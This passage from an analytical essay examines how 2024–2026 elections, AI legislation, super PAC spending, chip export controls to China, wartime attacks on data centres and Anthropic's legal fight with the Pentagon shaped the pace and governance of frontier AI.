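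An unchanged slope also doesn't prove that politics had no effect. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a policy from January 2025 may not affect models until 2027. Two policies may cancel out, for instance if one makes it easier to build power stations and another makes chips more expensive. The slope might also have changed if nobody had intervened. Amodei says that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026. If he is right, the pauses could have held back an acceleration even though the slope stayed steady.

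OpenAI may soon provide better data. It has promised to publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If it publishes often enough, a pause of a few weeks could be visible in the data, because other labs' releases would not hide it.

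## What elections and elected governments changed

No government is known to have ordered the pauses of 2026, but elected politicians made a lot of AI policy in the same period. We can ask both whether the losing candidate would have made the same policy and whether the policy changed what any lab did, because a policy can depend entirely on who won and still have no effect on labs.

### The 2024 presidential election

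Some consequences of the 2024 US election were easy to predict. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office.

People who worried about AI disagreed about what else the election result would mean. Some preferred Kamala Harris, partly because they thought the public wanted regulation and a healthy democracy would provide it. Others doubted that anyone knew how the election would affect the danger. One argument for a less democratic government was that voters would protect AI once they found it useful, whereas an autocrat could stop it after persuading only a few people. The comparison was with petrol taxes, which American politicians have kept low for fear of angry drivers.

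So far voters have not protected AI in this way. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause work on advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted them to continue (UA.News, *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*). People might feel differently if a pause took away a product they used every day.

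Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Its revocation depended heavily on the election, because Harris would almost certainly have kept the order. She was Biden's vice-president and had announced the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing centre, in November 2023.

Its effect on the labs is much harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it was still working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in June 2026. The Capabilities Index also shows no clear change of pace when Trump took office.

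Trump later moved part of the way back towards Biden's policy. About 16 months after revoking Biden's order, he signed one that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that the new order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model before release. Companies can refuse, which they could not legally do under Biden's reporting rule, though that rule did not ask them to delay a release. Any president probably has a reason to examine more capable models before release, so this part of AI policy may depend less on elections than it seemed to in January 2025.

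### State laws and the attempt to override them

Trump and his allies in Congress also wanted preemption, meaning federal law or action that overrides state laws on the same matter. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed a provision in a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for 10 years. Butler (2025) recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that Marsha Blackburn, another Republican senator, proposed the amendment that removed the provision. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

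That margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because senators who expect to lose often vote with the majority. But Republicans could not pass the ban even though they controlled both chambers and the presidency. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that they failed a second time, then tried to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills.

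In December 2025 Trump tried to do some of this without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Butler, who directs a privacy group, argued that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, agreed and said his state would continue to regulate AI. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models.

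California already had such a law, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who warn about dangers. Illinois followed in 2026.

The result of the presidential election doesn't explain California's law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024, and California held no election for governor between that veto and his signing of the later law. Trump's victory may even have helped the state laws pass, since Harris might have persuaded Democratic states to wait for a federal law.

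These laws probably changed the leading labs' behaviour only a little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies before any state required it. The laws matter more for labs that would rather publish nothing. Labs that do publish still have considerable freedom. California lets a developer change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

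Trump's administration had more success in Utah, where the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Then the White House told the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI clearly didn't end his political career, although we don't know how many people voted for him because of it.

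Colorado passed a law in 2024 about AI systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Because a lab and an elected government both opposed the law, it is hard to say which mattered more. The Justice Department probably would not have sued if Harris had been president, but xAI could have sued alone.

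### European law and an American promise

The European Union's AI Act is much stronger than any of these state laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, take it off the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

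The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, so a somewhat different Parliament would almost certainly have approved it too. National governments had more influence on its contents. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral, but the final version kept binding rules.

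OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice on how to comply with the Act, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. These different responses may reflect the outlooks of the labs' leaders, but Meta has to obey the Act even without signing the code. Four months of enforcement is too short a time to tell whether any lab now builds its models differently.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main American agreement of that year. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that Trump described it as an accord to "self-police".

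Harris might well have secured a similar accord, since Biden got voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. The accord probably added little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to let in outside evaluators. It could matter more at Meta and xAI if they keep to it.

A lab could abandon the accord as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but if it ignored the AI Act, it would have to pay fines or give up its European customers.

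### Voters and data centres in 2026

In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

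The 56% doesn't mean AI decided most people's votes, because a voter could call several issues major. Exit polls found that people worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* similarly describes data centres as important to over half of voters but not their most crucial issue. The poll also can't show how many people would have voted for the other party if AI had not been an issue.

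A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 comes closer to answering that question. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, which the survey's researchers wrote for TPM, reports that 65% of respondents opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Opponents preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. They were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had loudly promoted data centres, so some people may have turned against them because they had turned against him.

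Voters expressed their views most clearly when they could vote on data centres directly. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 local measures in 10 states, and voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. Other trackers give slightly different totals. Many of the measures are much weaker than a ban. Several apply only to sites above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval.

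The effect on AI could be small. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects. These total 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts companies expect to open by 2027. Analysts told Reuters that companies may also build in other states, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. National Law Review adds that limits on new sites could help the owners of existing ones by making those sites more valuable.

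Texas could have a larger effect, because it accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship, has promised to halt construction. But her opponent, Greg Abbott, had already said that Texas would stop issuing new permits, a year after he predicted that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". Hinojosa said he had halted permits in name only, and a campaign group found that the state was still issuing some.

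Hinojosa's victory could substantially change where companies build if she was right about Abbott. But if Abbott meant what he said, the two candidates would have done much the same thing, and the election influenced policy mainly by frightening him before anyone voted. Comparing the candidates' policies would miss this influence, because both were responding to the same voters.

### What AI money bought

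Developers also influence elections, mostly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million raised by the group's Public First Action came from Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the group on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

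NDTV Profit gives these results, with a few races still undecided:

| Network | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 | 85% |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 | 59% |

Leading the Future looks more successful, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose that a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning without its help and 8 who each have a 25% chance. If its money changes nothing, it should still expect

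40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2 winners.

A group with no influence at all would then have a win rate of 86%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the raw rate is nearly useless for measuring the effect of the money. To estimate that effect, we would have to compare the results with what forecasters expected before the group spent anything. Public First's lower rate may only mean that it chose harder races.

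White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, separates safe seats from competitive ones. AI and cryptocurrency groups backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. White's totals are weaker evidence about AI money than they seem, because about $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing sides was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

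AI groups mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races by late October. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most Republicans backed by either network lost too, but Republicans did badly across the country, so their losses aren't good evidence that AI money hurt them.

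About three-quarters of the money went to primaries. That may have been sensible, since the primary effectively decides who represents a safe district. The most expensive contest was for a Democratic seat in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Weigel (2025) suggested in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attacks may have helped Bores at first by making him better known. He lost by 35% to 39%.

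In a race that close, $8 million could have decided the result. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so he will probably vote for regulation too. Leading the Future may have hoped mainly to deter other politicians from writing similar laws. If so, it didn't deter Scott Wiener or Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who had written major state AI laws and won House seats with Public First's help.

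Developers also spent money against each other. In an Illinois primary in March, a committee linked to Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to support Jesse Jackson Jr., and one funded by Anthropic spent about $1 million to oppose him. According to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026), advertisements in the Illinois races seldom mentioned technology and instead promised to fight Trump. The donors seem to have doubted that arguing openly for their own policies would win votes.

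Donors can't be sure of getting the policies they want, even when their candidates win. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who came out in favour of state AI regulation after he was elected governor of Florida. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but they lost nearly all the statewide races there, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly all the local votes on data centres, despite outspending their opponents by about 100 to 1, according to an advocacy group's estimate in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

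A lab's own staff can limit its leaders' political spending. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million. This is a rare case of researchers clearly disagreeing with a top executive and getting their way, though the dispute was over his donations, not how OpenAI trains its models. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

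Pro-AI spending may still work better in Congress than at the polls, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network would need only 41 senators to block a bill. But Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

Developers probably influenced the election more through the AI systems and data centres they built than through their political donations. NDTV Profit attributes Americans' growing concern about AI to the backlash against data centres and a series of hacks that used AI, neither of which any donor wanted as a campaign issue.

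### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill went to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

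The bill would make developers of the most capable models publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent checks. Saxena quotes a California Democrat who said large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. That part of the bill might change little for labs that already do both.

Its emergency powers would change more. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The penalty would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

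Under this bill, the government as well as the lab could decide when it was safe to resume after a pause like those of 2026. But the secretary of commerce works for the president, who will normally be Trump until January 2029, and Trump has rejected a slowdown, so the government might not use this power.

The midterms have already affected what the bill says about preemption. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. She has not published a full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to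 the changes. If Republicans had kept the House, she would have needed their support to pass anything, so she probably would not have proposed these changes.

Other members have gone further in their promises, as Crowell & Moring's survey shows:

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans and audits, and allow emergency orders | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
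| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers able to shut their systems down, and let the government order it | A congressman plans to push for it |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place | A congressman reportedly plans to introduce it |

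Any of these bills not passed before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. Even if every Democrat in the Senate supports a bill, it will normally need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoes it, supporters will need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House.

The outgoing Congress did pass one bill that could affect AI. It speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, making it easier to build the power supplies that data centres need. The House approved it on 1 December, four weeks after voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot. The vote was 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reports that the bill sets deadlines for environmental reviews and restricts lawsuits,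 and that Trump has said he will sign it. The version introduced in September also required federal regulators to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Some Democrats wanted to hold out for a better bill, since their party would control both chambers in January.

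## War and rivalry between states since 2022

The permitting bill may help American companies power more computers, but governments also decide which countries can buy the chips inside them. A state in conflict with another can change AI by denying its rival the inputs it needs, destroying its rival's facilities, creating military demand for AI, or compelling its own companies to cooperate. Only destroying facilities requires a war, since the fear of a future one can be enough to prompt the other three.

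### Denying chips to China

In October 2022 Joe Biden's administration introduced export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100, which had been legal to buy until then, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes. Nvidia designed weaker chips that the rules still allowed. A year later the government extended the rules to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed another, the H20.

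Donald Trump's administration loosened the controls in December 2025, when it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months, arguing that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. But Trump had also recently met China's president, Xi Jinping, so the lobbying may not be the whole explanation.

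Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Officials would review each application individually instead of refusing it by default. A company could export to China no more than half of what it sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff.

The election probably mattered here. Kamala Harris served in the administration that created and repeatedly tightened the controls, so she would have been less likely to approve the sales. AI developers' views mattered less. Huang sells chips to AI labs but doesn't run one. Dario Amodei, who runs a lab, publicly compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea but failed to stop them.

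Few chips reached Chinese data centres even after the US government permitted sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips. The government had approved 879,868 of them, or 26%, by May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The companies had not yet delivered any of the approved chips. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

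The Chinese government seems to have been the main obstacle to H200 sales to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the buyers held back after guidance from the government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips. It was also reportedly worried that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities. In July an American official still described exports as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

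Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then received about 10,000 H200s each. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that China's planning agency was approving each purchase individually and keeping most of the licensed chips outside the mainland. A few other companies later received similar numbers, but about 600,000 chips were still in Hong Kong in November. That month, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China but did not explain why.

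A chip approved by the US government reached a Chinese lab only if the Chinese government also allowed it, so Trump's decision made much less difference than the number of approvals suggests.

### How much computing power China has

Estimates of Chinese computing power differ mainly in what they count:

| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total |
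| ChinaTalk | Also counts smuggled chips and foreign chips used over the internet | About an eighth of the world total |
| Institute for Progress | Huawei's production in 2026 | About 1–2% of American production |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives the lowest estimate of China's share of the world total and finds that this share has fallen over time. It leaves out smuggled chips, which could be numerous. The third estimate, by Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, puts Huawei's chips at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

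ChinaTalk estimates that the world's total computing power is equivalent to 20 million H100s, so the 5% that Epoch AI says Chinese companies owned would be about 1 million. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. If each of the nearly 880,000 approved H200s counts as one H100, delivering all of them would have increased Chinese companies' computing power by almost 90%. Delivering 10,000 to each of ten companies would have increased it by 10%.

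These figures don't measure the effect of the export controls, which depends on how much computing power China would have had without them. A rough baseline comes from Nvidia, which reported in 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had been bringing in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had continued to buy a fifth of the world's leading chips, they would own about four times as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates they do. This probably overstates the effect, since the baseline includes other countries and Chinese companies might not have kept up with the enormous growth in American spending.

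According to a leaked transcript from May 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is authentic. Tom's Hardware reports that the company repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, which would explain why Beijing let in any Nvidia H200s.

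The controls have not stopped Chinese labs from building strong models such as DeepSeek's R1. These labs can partly make up for having fewer chips by learning from American models. American labs have much more computing power, but this has so far put them only months ahead in capability. It may matter more for how many customers a lab can serve or how many AI agents it can run on research.

### The push for tighter controls

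American policy began to change again in November 2026, partly because of a scandal. The New York Times reported that Huang had a close relationship with a businesswoman whom American intelligence officials believed to be working for China. Her former company, Megaspeed, was a major Nvidia customer that investigators suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed it to.

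On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed on a list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology.

Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict more of the machines that make chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three have a good chance of becoming law.

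A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. The scandal and the midterms happened within days of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change. Congress had also been working on the three bills for months, and both parties supported restrictions. Huang's case still shows that a chance event in one person's life can affect a policy that people usually explain by the rivalry between two great powers.

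### Attacks on data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires.

Cloud companies group their data centres so that customers can keep working if one group fails. Amazon had three such groups in the Emirates, and the attacks badly impaired two of them. Computing, storage and database services failed, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Several banks and payment companies reported disruption, as did the taxi and delivery app Careem.

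The attacks showed that a state can disable commercial computing with fairly cheap weapons, but they probably had almost no effect on the pace of frontier AI. The leading American labs do most of their training in the United States, and the damaged sites mainly served ordinary businesses in the region.

The Gulf was expected to become more important to AI. OpenAI and several partners are building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, on a site that could eventually hold five gigawatts. They had planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In April Iran threatened the project by name. The partners did not announce a cancellation in response, and one would be hard to hide. Any delay would be hard to attribute to the war, because the project also depends on power equipment, financing and American permission to import the chips.

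Such a delay would still have a limited effect. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal about 0.5% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in the United States by 2027, and the full gigawatt equals about 2.6%. Companies could also build some of the missing capacity elsewhere. The Emirates would lose much more than the labs, because OpenAI could replace a site in the Gulf with one in another country, which would not help the Emirati government make its own country a centre of AI.

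### Dependence on Taiwan

Taiwan's chip factories are far harder to replace. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021) found that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2019. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, but in 2025 it still used its newest methods in Taiwan and did most of the work of joining processors to their memory there.

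The same study estimated that replacing Taiwan's factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. Money might be the smaller problem, since four American technology companies now invest about twice that in a year. A new factory also needs machines that only a few companies can make, and thousands of engineers who know how to use them.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, and a blockade about half as much. Such estimates depend heavily on how long the fighting lasts and which countries join in. They also cover the whole economy and don't directly measure the effect on AI.

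A simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips was about to triple in a year, and that a war eliminated 90% of new production. The stock would grow by 20% instead of 200%, leaving labs at the end of the year with

1.2 / 3 = 40%

of the computing power they had expected. Existing chips would keep working, so AI wouldn't go backwards. But the training runs planned for the following years would have to be much smaller, unless better methods made up for the loss.

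A war might also change who leads in AI. By the Institute for Progress's figures, American production in 2026 is at least 43 times Huawei's. If American companies lost 90% of theirs and Huawei lost nothing, the ratio would fall to about 4. That assumption is extreme, because sanctions, blockades or direct attacks would probably hurt China's factories too. But a war could still greatly narrow the gap between the two countries' labs, even if neither country's labs made better decisions.

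No lab's decision to pause or publish a model has had an effect close to this size. But a war over Taiwan has not happened, so its estimated effect has to be multiplied by the chance that it will. If that chance were 2% in a given year and the war would set AI back by three years, the expected delay would be about 22 days, roughly twice the length of OpenAI's September pause. The 2% and the three years are both guesses, and the comparison does not count the people who would die in such a war.

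### Ukraine and military AI

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created urgent demand for AI that can steer a drone through the last part of its flight. Both armies use small drones that pilots steer by radio, and each jams the other's radio links. A drone that can recognise its target and steer itself can still hit it after losing contact with the pilot.

Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need an average of 6.7 drones per hit without it and 1.3 with it. Results must vary with the weather, the target and the enemy's defences, but even half that improvement would be valuable to an army short of pilots.

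The war also produced training data that nobody could have collected in peacetime. By late 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered 2 million hours of video from drone crews, according to Reuters. Developers can use such recordings to train a model to recognize a camouflaged tank from above.

But most of this work involves small, single-task models that have to run on a cheap computer inside a drone that will soon be destroyed, which is quite different from training a chatbot with tens of thousands of advanced chips. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was arguing for a bill to control advanced AI chips when he claimed in the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that they "drive everything taking place on the battlefields in Iran, Russia, and Ukraine". What we know about Ukraine's drones doesn't support his claim.

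Developers of general-purpose models loosened their limits on military use while the war continued. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Wall Street Journal later reported that American forces had used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

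These changes are difficult to attribute to the war in Ukraine. They came two or three years after the invasion, when the models had become more useful and labs were looking for large customers. Executives often justified the changes by pointing to China. The war may have made military work more acceptable to the labs' staff, but there is little evidence that it changed how any lab trained its main models.

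### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Military demand gave the government a reason to care about what a model would refuse to do. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Defense Department since March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025, the department insisted that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

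Amodei accepted that the armed forces should make operational decisions, but argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, but he refused to give way. The department did not carry out the threat. Instead, on 4 March, it formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label traditionally used for companies linked to foreign adversaries. This stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

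The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation because it violated the company's right to free speech. An appeals court in Washington had already refused to suspend the other while the case continued. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the judges weighed Anthropic's mainly financial losses against the government's need to manage procurement during an active conflict. The war with Iran therefore seems to have strengthened the government's legal position.

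On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary.

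Anthropic replied that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to potentially every government contractor. On 13 October it asked the court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, only one of the two designations stands, and other federal agencies can still use Claude.

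The dispute is unusually good evidence about developers' outlook, because Anthropic gave up business to keep two rules its leaders believed in. It could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, about 0.25% of the $81.3 billion the company raised in November, though losing contractors as customers may have cost it more. A lab that depended on military orders would have found it much harder to refuse.

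Anthropic's refusal had less effect on what the armed forces could do. Within hours of the break in February, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those limits work as he described, Anthropic's position may have helped to set the terms of OpenAI's agreement. Otherwise, the department got from OpenAI what Anthropic had refused to provide.

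The government failed to change Claude's rules but punished Anthropic for keeping them. That could still influence other labs, which now know they may be punished for refusing. The court also accepted that a lab's power over its model's values could be a reason for the state to distrust the lab.

### Has the government taken over?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would go much further and be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it implausible that officials would leave superintelligence to a startup, especially one that couldn't protect its secrets from China. He wrote that the labs might join more or less voluntarily, as defence contractors do, and that their leading researchers would move to a secure site.

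In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but by early December 2026 no such programme was publicly known to exist. Private companies still owned the frontier models and decided when to train them. The government could keep a small project secret, but it would struggle to hide a takeover of companies with public shareholders and customers around the world.

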